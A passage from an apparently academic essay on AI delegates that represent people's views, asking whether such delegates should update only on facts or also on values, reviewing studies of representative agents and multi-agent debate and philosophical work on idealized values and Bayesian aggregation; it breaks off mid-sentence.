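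Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI systems should be accurate and honest even when people would prefer otherwise. They consider counterfactual questions a real but partial improvement on training an AI with people's immediate reactions. One of their objections is that using these questions still makes accuracy depend on what people prefer instead of on how things are. This objection has little force against a facts-only delegate, which gets its facts from experts and uses the principal's answers only to learn what she would want in each case.

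Their other, more serious objection is that the method assumes the person's existing beliefs won't distort their answers. Ruth may agree to suppose that executions deter nobody, but still think that they must frighten someone. If she then says she would still support executions, the interviewer will record a terminal value that she doesn't have. She may also see where the question is leading and defend her position.

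The designer can check for this by varying the stipulated probability of a flood. If Marta's stakes are (2, 1), she should ask for 4.5 flood crates per drought crate when the probability is 0.1, 1.5 when it is 0.25, and 0.5 when it is 0.5. If she asks for 4.5 at 0.1 but 3 at 0.25, her answers don't fit any single pair of stakes.

But a steady bias would pass this check. Suppose Marta values the crates equally, but whenever anyone states the odds of a flood, she doubles them in her head. She treats odds of 1 to 9 as 2 to 9, so she asks for 4.5 flood crates. She treats 1 to 3 as 2 to 3, and asks for 1.5. She treats even odds as 2 to 1, and asks for 0.5. All her answers fit stakes of (2, 1), so the designer will build the wrong delegate. Counterfactual questions solve the identification problem only if the principal adopts the belief she is asked to suppose, and the designer can't observe whether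 she does.

Asking may also change the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people often construct a preference when asked for it. For example, they like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. A designer who interviews a principal about a question he has never considered may be helping to create the value she records.

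Kanwal and Tran propose a way to govern AI systems that influence people over long periods. Their model tracks a person's beliefs and preferences as separate variables that both change over time. One of its constraints, which they call epistemic integrity, requires that the system should not be expected to make a person's factual errors worse, where those errors affect what she wants:

E[error(b at time t + 1)] ≤ error(b at time t)

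Here b is any belief that influences her preferences, and E is the expected value. They specify that this covers factual error, not moral disagreement. The system may also correct errors where there is reliable evidence. In their earlier research, students changed their preferences about education after learning that some of their folk theories were wrong.

A second constraint, bounded influence, limits how far and how fast the system may shift a person's preferences, compared with how they would have developed under some baseline. Together, the two constraints come close to a facts-only rule for a living person, since her beliefs may improve while the system leaves most of her values alone. But Kanwal and Tran offer only a mathematical sketch, and they acknowledge that the system has to infer beliefs and preferences from what the person says and does. If it mistook a change in Marta's stakes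 for a change in her credences, it could shift her values without counting the shift against the limit.

### Copying a person

Researchers have nevertheless started to build AI representatives of real people. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) formally defines what such a representative should achieve. It should have the same effect on the group as the person would, so that the decision procedure leads to equally good outcomes by the participants' own standards. It can do this without using the same words as the person.

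Jarrett and colleagues tested this with data from 2,290 people in the United Kingdom, who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a statement for the group, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained language models to write the criticisms, given the person's opinion and the draft, and tested them on people and questions that were not in the training data. When criticisms from the trained models replaced the real ones, the revised statements scored almost as well as the originals. Criticisms from untrained models led to clearly worse statements. The scores came from another model that predicts how far people would agree with a statement, so no participant judged the results.

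One participant thought that a wealth tax should be mandatory, but that the wealthy would take their money elsewhere if it were too severe. The larger trained model, writing on this person's behalf, agreed with the draft but said the tax should not be so severe that people would leave the country. This is a good imitation, and it copies the factual belief that the participant's view depends on along with the values. If economists found that hardly anyone leaves, a delegate updated only on facts might argue for a much higher tax. We can't tell from the imitation whether this participant would want one.

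By Jarrett and colleagues' definition, correcting a participant's mistakes makes a representative worse if the corrections change the outcome. They say they did not train the models to be factual and that the models carry over people's biases. They intend the models for simulating decision procedures before real people use them, and the mistakes are worth keeping for that purpose.

### Habermolt

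*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and keeps a *memory*, a free-text document about the user's views that it uses in every deliberation. In each deliberation, the agent writes an *opinion*, a short text on how the user would see the issue. It also ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. Agents can join deliberations at regular intervals without the user's involvement. The user can also send the agent to a particular deliberation, and the agent then interviews the user on that topic before joining.

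Users can edit the memory, the opinions and the rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the group's decision. Because few people will check their agents' actions, the site sends each user a weekly email about the action most likely to have misrepresented them. A language model chooses this action by comparing the agent's actions with the agent's memory.

Low and colleagues measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were, with higher scores meaning more alike. Opinions that agents wrote autonomously scored 0.745, and those written after an interview on the topic scored 0.649. In the most extreme case, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is". Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, scored 0.747. Agents with longer memories wrote opinions that were no more distinctive,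 and if anything slightly more alike.

Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, compared with 766 autonomous ones, and the users who were interviewed may have had more unusual views. But the most likely explanation is that agents fill gaps in their memories with what the language model would say by default. This should worry a designer who wants to update delegates only on facts. Shared facts would also make delegates' opinions more alike, so an observer who saw a hundred delegates converge could not tell whether they had learned the same facts or lost their principals' values.

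The memory does not separate beliefs from values. A user might delete a sentence because she has read a new study or because she no longer cares about the issue, and the agent would treat both edits the same. The weekly email could also work against factual updating. If an agent changed its position after learning something new, it would contradict its memory, and the site might flag the change as a misrepresentation, though the user could then say whether she accepted it.

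### Google DeepMind's pluralistic agents

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, reports the largest test with human participants. The agents divided a budget between four priorities in an area of AI policy. For privacy, for example, the priorities were requiring consent for the use of personal data, limiting government surveillance, collecting less data, and paying people for their data. The researchers chose budgets because the agents in earlier trials agreed almost immediately when writing open-ended rules.

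Each of the 746 participants went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic. In one, an agent interviewed the participant and then represented them in a discussion with other agents, while a separate AI, the Policy Writer, drafted and revised the budget. In another, the participant joined the discussion directly, alongside four AI agents playing other people. In the third, a single AI interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.6 for taking part directly, 6.9 for being represented and 6.1 for the single AI.

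Before involving people, Anthis and colleagues ran 5,947 discussions in which the agents represented simulated people, and varied the instructions that these people gave. Agents told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative had more influence over the final budget. In a repeat with only Google's models, every ten extra words per message brought the final budget 0.36 percentage points closer to what the person wanted, and every step down a ten-point scale of cooperativeness brought it 0.34 points closer. Increasing message length from about 5 to 100 words would therefore bring the budget about 3.4 points closer. By comparison, people's own groups produced budgets only 6.2 points closer to their wishes than other groups did.

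Instructions to argue analytically, with logical steps and evidence, made no significant difference. The agents were not settling a factual question, so this result doesn't show that evidence has no effect on them. But if principals can get their way by having their delegates talk more, the outcome will depend on how much the delegates talk as well as on facts and values.

The study also measured how far participants' own preferred budgets moved, which was an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 points when an agent represented them. Anthis and colleagues warn that a person who is not present has no opportunity to reconsider their beliefs. The small gap between the two figures may understate this risk, because represented participants still rated the discussion as it happened, whereas a busy principal might never look at it. Some of the movement may also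 be noise, since no group answered the same question twice without a discussion in between.

The figures also don't show whether a person's beliefs or values changed, because a budget, like Marta's choice of crates, depends on both. Someone who moves 15 points of the budget towards limiting surveillance may have learned how much surveillance governments do, or may have come to care more about privacy.

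Anthis and colleagues published their agents' instructions, which include a rule about revising the principal's view. The agent should pay particular attention to the person's reasons. If the discussion disproves a reason or produces strong evidence against it, the agent may change its mind about how best to represent the person. It must present any revised view as something the person might think, and never say that the person has changed their opinion. This is close to a facts-only rule, and more careful than any rule in the other systems.

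But the same instructions tell the agent to adjust its position if someone gives a good reason against it, and add: "Change your mind when the arguments warrant it." An argument that privacy matters more than profit would count as a good reason, and so would a study of data breaches. How readily the agent changes its position also depends on its persona and its cooperativeness score.

The interview would make a stricter rule hard to follow. The agent asks how to divide the money and then asks two more questions, but it isn't instructed to find out which of the person's views depend on facts. In one published example, a simulated person wants strict safety records for AI in biological research. The agent asks how to keep the records from slowing down urgent medical work, and the person replies that with a well-designed process, following the rules takes seconds. The person's whole position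 may depend on that factual claim, but the agent thanks them and ends the interview without asking what they would want if the records delayed new medicines by a year.

### Models that adopt each other's values

Delegates built from language models may also change their values without being told to. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had three models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, all now well behind the leading ones. Each gave a verdict and an explanation, read the others' and could then revise its own, for up to four rounds. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48, such as personal autonomy or empathy.

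When two models started a debate in disagreement and reached consensus, the overlap between their values rose by 30 to 60 percent, compared with 6 to 17 percent when they never reached consensus. Sachdeva and van Nuenen also looked for "inherited" values, which a model mentioned only after changing its verdict and which its opponent had mentioned first. Claude and Gemini often inherited GPT's concern with personal liberty, while GPT most often inherited empathy.

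Both models had read the same story, so they had no new facts to learn, though one might have pointed out a detail the other had missed. Most of the change must therefore have come from something other than a factual update. It is less clear that the models' values changed. A model that switches to its opponent's verdict has to justify it, and the easiest way to do that is to repeat the opponent's reasons. The labels are also rough, because the labelling model's labels and a human judge's overlapped by only about half.

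Speaking order mattered a great deal. When the models answered at the same time, GPT changed its verdict in at most 3.1 percent of dilemmas. When they took turns, almost 90 percent of debates between Claude and GPT ended in the first round if Claude spoke first, but only 40 percent did if GPT spoke first. A delegate that updates only on facts has no reason to change its vote just because it spoke second.

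These models weren't representing anyone, and a delegate with firm instructions might resist better. But Anthis and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with assigned political positions drifted towards the language model's own views during a debate.

### A test for facts-only updating

None of these systems separates changes in factual beliefs from changes in values. Jarrett and colleagues' representatives copy both beliefs and values, Habermolt's users can change either without saying which, and Google DeepMind's agents may respond to any good argument. None of the studies compared how agents respond to a new fact and to a purely moral argument, which would show whether a delegate updates on facts while holding its values fixed.

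Such a test could use the supervised drug-use site and a principal like Delegate C's, who gives disorder three times the weight. Suppose she initially expects 10 lives saved and 2 units of disorder, so she scores the site at +4 and supports it. The experimenter interviews her, builds several copies of her delegate and puts each in a discussion where it hears something different.

| What the delegate hears | What a facts-only delegate should do |
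|---|---|
| A sound study finds 6 lives saved and 3 units of disorder | Oppose the site, which now scores −3 |
| An eloquent argument, with no new facts, that disorder deserves twice as much weight as she gives it | Keep supporting the site, although accepting the argument would give 10 − 6 × 2 = −2 |
| A sound study of something she doesn't care about | Keep supporting the site |
| The first study, followed by proof that someone made up its data | Oppose the site, then support it again |

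A delegate has to pass the test in every row, because one that never changed its mind would pass the second and third, and one that gave way to any confident speaker would pass the first. The last row tests whether the study alone caused the change. If the delegate still opposes the site after learning that the data were invented, the discussion has changed something other than its beliefs about the study.

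The experimenter should also ask each delegate, before and after the discussion, how many lives the site would have to save to justify one unit of disorder. The answer should be three both times, regardless of what the delegate has heard or how it now votes. To detect the effects of style, she could repeat the test with longer and shorter messages and different speaking orders.

Another version of the test would use pairs of principals who, like the two possible Martas, make the same choices for different reasons. Their delegates should vote the same way until they learn the true probability of a flood, and then vote differently. A delegate trained only to imitate past votes could do this only by luck, so the test would show whether the interview had revealed what each principal values.

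The correct answers have to come from the principals. The experimenter could ask each of them in advance how they would vote if various findings were true, and withhold some of the answers from the delegate. These answers would have the same biases as any answers to hypothetical questions, but they would be a better standard than the principal's vote after she hears the whole discussion. By then the eloquent argument might have persuaded her, in which case a delegate that had followed the rule perfectly would disagree with her.

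## Whether a delegate's values should stay fixed

If an argument changes a principal's values but not her delegate's, a defender of fixed values would call the delegate loyal, while a defender of full reflection would say it no longer represents her.

### Recognition and consent

One argument for keeping a delegate's values fixed is that a principal should be able to recognise the delegate as her own. This argument assumes that a delegate represents her only if she recognises its aims, and that she will recognise them if she already shares them.

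Philosophers of well-being have defended something like the first assumption. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes the intuition that the goals by which we judge a person's life must not be completely alien to her own. Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what is good for a person must connect with what she cares about. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, discusses a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. A version of her who fully understood their discomfort would have to feel for them, and might want her to stop. But if the actual woman lacks empathy, she may not care what that version wants, just as someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie to please an imaginary self who loves it.

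Sarch (2010) examines five of Rosati's arguments for such a connection and concludes that none succeeds. But this dispute is about what is good for a person, whereas a delegate's job is to represent her. Even if empathy would be good for the blunt woman, she could reasonably object to a delegate that voted as though she had it.

The second assumption is weaker. Learning facts can make a delegate unrecognisable even if its values stay the same, as happened when the believer's delegate concluded that God does not exist. Someone who changes her mind about a moral question, meanwhile, usually recognises the new view as hers because she remembers how she reached it. Recognition may depend more on whether the principal could follow the delegate's reasoning than on whether the delegate learned only facts.

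Another argument for keeping values fixed is that rivals are more likely to accept a process that does not aim to convert them. A Catholic and an atheist writing rules for a hospital might both let their delegates learn medicine, but neither would want to send a delegate that could come back agreeing with the other side.

The consent argument assumes that people fear losing their values more than they hope to win converts. If two rivals each think the better arguments are on their side, both may prefer full reflection. Arbital argues that rivals could agree to it as long as nobody knows the result. Alice may want an AI to follow her extrapolated volition instead of Bob's, but she can't persuade Carol or Dennis to support this unless they expect her volition to agree with theirs. Extrapolating everyone's volition is then the obvious compromise. The consent argument is therefore strongest for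 people who hold their values out of faith or loyalty and don't expect to win a debate. Even they may object to a facts-only rule if, like the believer, they have values that depend on disputed facts.

### Persuasion and the order of arguments

Fixing a delegate's values also prevents persuasion from being mistaken for learning. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would have this effect on her. The novel might be brainwashing, or it might reveal a better way to live, but she would certainly believe the latter after reading it.

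Carlsmith considers testing for manipulation by asking whether the same method could have persuaded the reader of anything at all. But this test would wrongly count people's attachment to their home town as manipulation, since they would have loved a different town if they had grown up there. It would also miss a manipulative novel that worked only because of its particular message. Full reflection needs some way to tell insight from manipulation, but a facts-only delegate does not. It can read the novel, learn whatever the book reveals about people, and remain an altruist.

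Even if a delegate's values are fixed, a manipulator can still distort its factual beliefs. If the delegate's principal hates cruelty to animals, a lobbyist could tell the delegate about every cruel farm and none of the decent ones, without saying anything false. But further evidence could correct the delegate's picture of farming, whereas it is unclear what would correct a value it had adopted from a novel.

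The order of arguments matters less under the facts-only rule, because a delegate that conditions correctly on evidence multiplies its odds by the strength of each piece, and multiplication gives the same result in any order. Suppose the delegate starts with odds of 1 to 1 that the drug-use site saves lives. One study multiplies the odds by 3, and another, independent study multiplies them by ½. The final odds are 3 to 2 whichever study comes first.

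Moral arguments may not combine like this. Suppose a delegate gives disorder a weight of 1, and each argument moves that weight halfway toward the weight it supports. One argument supports a weight of 5 and another supports a weight of 0. The site would save 6 lives and cause 3 units of disorder.

| Order | Weight after the first argument | Weight after the second | Score of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
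| The argument for 5, then the argument for 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 6 − 3 × 1.5 = +1.5 |
| The argument for 0, then the argument for 5 | 0.5 | 2.75 | 6 − 3 × 2.75 = −2.25 |

The delegate hears the same two arguments in both cases but supports the site in one and opposes it in the other. Carlsmith worries that full reflection could work the same way, so that a person who read every book and had every experience would end up with values that depended on which ones came first.

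He also gives an everyday example, in which a man meets Suzy, who loves the Stoics, is into cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. The man moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. A delegate that fixed his values after this would make the effects of meeting Suzy permanent. The facts-only rule prevents further accidents like this but doesn't undo earlier ones. A defender of reflection could propose hearing the arguments in many orders and keeping only the conclusions that most orders produce. That might work, but nobody knows how many conclusions would survive.

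The mathematical advantage also requires delegates that condition correctly on evidence. The language models in the debates might not do this, since the outcome depended on who spoke first.

### The ancient Greeks

Arbital suggests that if the ancient Greeks had programmed a superintelligence with their own values, it would have pursued glorious deaths in battle. This is a caricature, but many Greeks did accept slavery, and a rule fixing values at that time might have preserved it.

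Facts alone would have changed some past views about slavery. Aristotle defended it partly by claiming that some people lack the capacity to deliberate, and a delegate updated only on facts could have learned that the people he had in mind did have this capacity. But if a slaveholder simply thought that foreigners didn't matter, his delegate would have kept that view.

Arbital accepts that not every change in values is an improvement. The Greeks would have needed a general description of good changes that they could accept without knowing the results. Arbital suggests changes that come from learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better. The facts-only rule allows only what follows from learning facts.

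We think the Greeks needed correcting because we hold our values rather than theirs. In Arbital's thought experiment, they see the result of their own reflection and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in it. If they could veto the result, their mistakes would remain, but without a veto they would be creating a future they abhorred. Our own reflection might horrify us just as much, and it is hard to say whether that would be a reason to stop it.

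A more modest version of the argument doesn't require us to judge another age. Carlsmith describes Cindy, an average utilitarian, who tries to make people's average happiness as high as possible. If she learned more about what this implies, she would switch to increasing total happiness. For example, suppose everyone in the world is suffering terribly, with a welfare of −100. Adding an equal number of people at −90 would raise the average to −95, so average utilitarianism counts their creation as an improvement. A facts-only delegate could work this out, since it only takes arithmetic, and would then vote to create them, which would appall Cindy.

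Perhaps average utilitarianism was only Cindy's theory about her values, and a better interviewer would have discovered what she really cared about. But the interviewer would have to do that by asking her about cases like this one and letting her reconsider. Cindy would then do her moral reflection in the interview, before the rule applied.

Whether a delegate's values should stay fixed depends partly on how long its decisions will last. If a delegate votes only on next year's donations, Cindy can replace it when she changes her mind. If the Greeks had given a superintelligence their values and held them fixed, they could not have replaced it later.

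### Ideal advisers

Some philosophers have tried to define what a person would conclude under ideal conditions. In 1952 Roderick Firth proposed that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. According to an entry on the website of the Swiss university EPFL, this observer knows all the non-moral facts, can vividly imagine them all, has no personal interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth could not require it to know the moral facts too, because his theory defines them by the observer's reactions. The observer is also impartial, so a delegate modelled on it would no longer favour its principal's own children.

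Peter Railton's adviser is closer to the person being advised, because it is a fully informed version of her. Her good is what this version would want her to want in her actual situation. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith similarly held that people have reason to do what fully rational versions of themselves would want them to do. He expected all fully rational people to agree on what to do in any given circumstances. If he is right, delegates in a moral parliament who reflected fully would eventually agree and have no need to vote.

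The philosopher David Sobel argued in the same year that full information may not produce a single authoritative adviser even for one person. *Against utilitarianism*, an online summary by gwern, reconstructs his argument. Suppose the adviser has to say whether a woman would be better off as a nun or a racing driver, and can judge a life properly only by living it. If the adviser lives as a nun first, she will bring memories to the racetrack that the woman herself would not have. If she forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all her memories at the end, she will look back on both lives from a point of view that neither the nun nor the driver would have. Her judgments at different times may also conflict, and it is unclear which should count.

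Rosati raised a related problem. In her example, as Norlin describes it, someone is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. To fully appreciate both lives, an adviser would have to change so completely between them that she might have no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not impossible. He suggests requiring the adviser to know everything the person is capable of knowing, instead of everything there is to know. Stephen Campbell, whose thesis gwern also discusses, thinks a rough ranking of lives can be accurate without being precise, as when people compare flavours of ice cream. These replies may be enough for a designer, who doesn't need a perfect adviser. But if several equally good advisers would vote differently, the designer still has to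 choose between them.

The facts-only rule mostly avoids this problem. Two copies of a delegate that start with the same credences and utility function, and update correctly on the same facts, will agree. They may still need to know how much the woman would enjoy being a nun, but they don't need to become nuns and ask themselves what they now want.

Carlsmith generalizes the problem by imagining a version of himself with full information, who would need something like a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" recommends filling the world with tiny mirrors that perform a computation that he can't explain and that is probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead. He would want the mirrors if he became galaxy Joe, but he isn't sure whether this shows that they are valuable or that galaxy Joe has gone wrong.

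Carlsmith finds no neutral way to decide which process of reflection to trust. Full information doesn't settle a conflict between two things a person wants for their own sake. Her present opinions about how to reflect may be confused or mistaken. If she trusts whichever process she would endorse after going through it, almost any process could pass, including brainwashing, which would make her endorse it if it succeeded. He concludes that our hypothetical selves are only possible advisers, and that we have to choose whether to listen to them.

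This doesn't show that values should stay fixed, either. Carlsmith contrasts people with Clippy, a robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips!" in a slot for its utility function. He thinks people have no such slot, only a tangle of conflicting attitudes, and that they partly create their values through their choices. If he is right, a designer who wants to fix a principal's values must first decide what to count as those values.

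### Whether there is anything to correct

Much of this dispute depends on metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any are true. Moral realists think some moral claims are true regardless of anyone's attitudes. Some realists believe in moral facts that *The despair of normative realism bot* describes as "over and above" the facts about the natural world.

If there are such truths, a delegate can have credences about them as it does about clams. Call a moral theory T, the delegate's credence in it p(T), and the expected utility of an action by that theory's standards EU_T(a). If the theories' scales are comparable, the delegate can score an action as

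EU(a) = Σ p(T) × EU_T(a)

A good moral argument changes p(T), just as a good study changes the estimated probability of a flood. For a moral realist, a delegate that learned every fact except the moral ones would ignore some of the most relevant evidence. If "facts" included moral facts, the facts-only rule would be close to full reflection.

Other philosophers think that values are only attitudes. Kirwin, discussing where realism about value seems implausible, points out that if one person likes vanilla ice cream and another likes peanut-butter-cup, it would be strange to insist that one of them is wrong. If moral values are similar, full reflection could change Daniel's opposition to executions but not make his values more correct.

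David Enoch makes this point in a 2005 paper, which a commenter on gwern's summary quotes. We charge a watch's battery so that the watch accurately shows the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, we would not have this reason to charge it. Jason Kawall explains that, on ideal-observer theories, acts are right because the observer would approve of them, not because she is good at detecting which acts are right. Enoch asks why, on such theories, anyone should improve the observer if there is no independent truth for her to get wrong.

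Neither position settles which rule to use. Someone who thinks values are attitudes may still want her delegate to reflect on its values, because she wants to be someone who listens to arguments. A realist may prefer to fix the delegate's values because he doesn't trust any available method of finding moral truth. Dai thinks we would need a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy works, to find a way of reflecting on values that everyone would accept.

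The principals will probably disagree about metaethics too, so a designer who imposes one rule on all of them may be taking a side. The designer could instead ask the principals which of their moral views they regard as beliefs that might be false. Ruth might say that all of hers could be mistaken, while Daniel might say that his opposition to executions is part of who he is. Their delegates would then follow different rules.

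### Research that no delegate will pay for

Fixed values also affect what delegates want to find out. In *Value Uncertainty and the Singleton Scenario*, Dai (2010) asked how someone unsure of her own utility function should act. He compared bargaining between delegates with weighting each possible function by its probability. A commenter objected that bargaining delegates do not value information about which values are right.

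The objection relies on a rule of probability that a person's present credence must equal the credence she expects, on average, to have after seeing the evidence. Otherwise she should already have changed her mind. If she gives a theory 60 percent credence, and a year of study has an even chance of raising this to 80 percent, it must also have an even chance of lowering it to 40 percent (½ × 80 + ½ × 40 = 60). The theory's delegates therefore expect to hold 60 percent of the seats on average whether she studies or not. The commenter compared moral research to a button that randomly moves votes between members of the parliament. The members might not mind pressing it, but they would not spend vast resources to do so, even though finding out what is right could be worth that much to the person.

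Lloyd, a philosopher who works on moral uncertainty, gives the example of someone who is 50 percent confident in each of two theories and could pay an oracle a small fee to learn which is correct. Suppose she has $100 to donate, the oracle charges $10, and the theories recommend different charities. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, by Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, describes splitting donations in proportion to credence as intuitively attractive and already common among philanthropists. If she splits her donation this way, the right charity gets $50. If she pays the oracle first, the right charity gets $90, so she should pay.

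If her delegates share her credences, both vote against paying, because each expects its charity to get ½ × $90 = $45 with the oracle and $50 without it. They might even refuse a free oracle. If a charity's first $50 does more good than its second, each delegate would prefer a certain $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing.

*Wheeling and dealing*, a Happier Lives Institute paper on bargaining between moral theories, lists the value of moral information as an open problem for the bargaining approach. Newberry and Ord avoid this problem by treating the parliament as if it appeared mid-session, with the seats already allocated.

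The commenter suggested that each delegate should make predictions as if its own values were correct. Both delegates would expect the oracle to favour them, and would agree to pay anything up to $50. The commenter added that the delegates could not reinterpret an unfavourable answer afterwards. They would fund the research only because they expect opposite answers, and one of them must be wrong. The suggestion also conflicts with a common-credences scheme, in which all delegates must assign the same probability to each answer.

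Reallocating seats, as Kira does when she loses confidence in a theory, lets the person act on the oracle's answer. But it doesn't make the delegates want to consult the oracle, because they are weighing the possible loss of seats. The person would have to order the research herself. Toby Ord, replying to Dai's post, said that he and Bostrom preferred to treat moral uncertainty like ordinary uncertainty where possible, and to use bargaining for hard cases, such as how much happiness is worth a broken promise. That approach lets the person calculate for herself that the oracle is worth the fee.

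Lloyd has also suggested that a person should keep to the contracts her delegates would have made earlier in her life if they had known the empirical facts she knows now. If she later lost confidence in a theory, its delegates might then keep some of what they had bargained for, so they would have less to fear from research. But the research would also have less effect on what she did.

Reallocation works much less well in a parliament that represents different people. If an oracle announced that Daniel was right about executions, giving him Ruth's seat would take away her vote because her opinion was wrong. Since her delegate isn't allowed to change its values either, it has no reason to fund the research.

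Ruth could authorise some changes herself. Her delegate might contain a small parliament of its own, with 80 percent of the seats for the view that only lives matter and 20 percent for Daniel's view. She could let it reallocate the seats in response to arguments, and tell it how much to spend looking for those arguments. Or she could say that her terminal value is to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. Her delegate would then pay the oracle, because the answer would tell it how to achieve its goal. But if there are no moral truths, it would be pursuing something that doesn't exist, like the delegate of the woman who wanted to obey God.

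### Rules in between

A designer might let a delegate change its principal's values only to correct inconsistencies. This sounds like a small exception, and the delegate needs a consistent ranking to calculate expected utilities. Arbital's example of inconsistent preferences is someone who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If he will pay a dollar for each swap to a topping he prefers, three swaps will bring him back to his original topping with three dollars less.

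Reversing any one of the three preferences would make them consistent. But each reversal puts a different topping first, so the delegate can't decide what to order from consistency alone. Arbital suggests letting the person choose among all three toppings at once, or working out what he would want after learning that his preferences are circular. If his answer depended heavily on how someone explained the circularity to him, the delegate could go back to the simpler method.

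Moral inconsistencies can be harder to resolve. Carlsmith describes Giovanni, who thinks it is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit, but permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child. He also thinks there is no morally relevant difference between the cases. If he had to give up one of these views, he would give up the last. Someone else might give up the second and start donating. A delegate could follow Giovanni's own preference, but it would then be changing his moral views as well as making them consistent.

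Another rule would allow only changes that the principal has endorsed in advance. This works well for Harriet, another of Carlsmith's characters, who has a sadistic desire for a co-worker to suffer but wishes she didn't. She could tell her delegate to ignore that desire. Carlsmith asks why her wish not to have the desire should take priority over the desire itself, since both are just desires. For a delegate, the answer may be that Harriet gives the instructions. That answer is less convincing if she is also torn about her instructions, or would have given different ones the day before.

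People can also authorise the wrong process. Someone might agree to any change that results from reading widely, without knowing that one novel would turn her into an egoist. If the designer told her about the novel, she would probably forbid it, although she would have been grateful for it afterwards. The delegate could instead report each proposed change and let her accept or reject it. But under this rule the Greeks would have rejected a future without glorious deaths, so it would protect people from manipulation but also preserve many of their mistakes.

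A principal could also fix only the values she is sure of. She might insist that her delegate always care about animals but let it consider arguments about how much insects matter. This would limit the damage if the delegate's reflection went wrong, but it wouldn't have helped the slaveholders, who were probably sure of their values too.

Any rule that lets delegates respond to moral arguments also gives rivals a reason to try to change their values. If Ruth's delegate can change its values during the negotiation and Daniel's cannot, Daniel's delegate may try to convert hers instead of offering a compromise. Ruth might then choose fixed values even though she would like to keep learning. She could instead have her delegate finish its moral reflection before the bargaining begins, and fix its values only then.

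## How shared facts change the bargaining

Even if delegates never change their values, their beliefs affect which deals they will make. Two delegates with opposed values may agree on something only because at least one of them is wrong about the facts. Correcting their beliefs can therefore end agreements as well as create them.

### A duel at dawn

Two gentlemen are deciding whether to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0, and losing, which would be fatal, at −2. Each is 90 percent sure he will win, so he expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = +0.7 and chooses to fight. If they learned they were equally good shots, each would expect 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and neither would fight.

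The example comes from *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004), where losing scores −5 and each man is at least 85 percent sure of winning. The men's agreement to fight is a *spurious agreement*, one that exists only because the parties hold different factual beliefs. With the simpler numbers, a man will fight only if he puts his chance of winning above two in three. If the men held the same beliefs, true or false, their chances would add up to 1, so they couldn't both be that high and at least one man would refuse to fight.

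Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper he had written in 1997, calls this "spurious unanimity" and gives it a general form. Let E be some event, and let c and c′ be two outcomes that two people rank in opposite orders. Action a leads to c if E happens and to c′ if it doesn't, while action b does the reverse. Person i's gain from a over b is then

EU_i(a) − EU_i(b) = (2p_i(E) − 1) × (u_i(c) − u_i(c′))

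If the first person thinks E is likely and prefers c, both factors are positive. If the second thinks E is unlikely and prefers c′, both are negative, so the product is again positive. They choose the same action even though they disagree about how likely E is and which outcome is better. Mongin shows that if two people satisfy Savage's axioms, have different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are infinitely many choices on which they agree spuriously. *Philippe Mongin*, an article about his work, gives the example of two confident sides that agree to go to war.

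### Why a mediator can't respect every agreement

Suppose a mediator combines the men's beliefs into one set of probabilities and their values into one utility function, then picks the action with the highest expected utility. If she averages them, the first man's chance of winning is (0.9 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.5. Whoever wins, the average value of the result is (1 − 2) / 2 = −0.5. She therefore forbids the duel, although both men want it.

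This violates the Pareto principle, which requires a group to prefer one option to another whenever all its members do. A cleverer formula than the average would not solve the problem. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, consider any method on which the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values:

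p_0 = f(p_1, …, p_n) and u_0 = g(u_1, …, u_n)

Here p_i and u_i are person i's credences and utility function, and p_0 and u_0 are the group's. They also require that the group adopt any belief all its members share, and that it never choose an action b when some available action a has EU_i(a) > EU_i(b) for every i. They prove that the only methods that always meet these conditions are dictatorial about beliefs, meaning that there is some person d such that p_0 = p_d, whatever everyone else believes.

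Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, proved related results that apply to a single group of people with given beliefs and values, rather than to a method that has to work for every group. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, includes a simple version for two people. Suppose that p_1 ≠ p_2 and that neither person's utility function is just a rescaled version of the other's. If the mediator has her own credences and utility function, and

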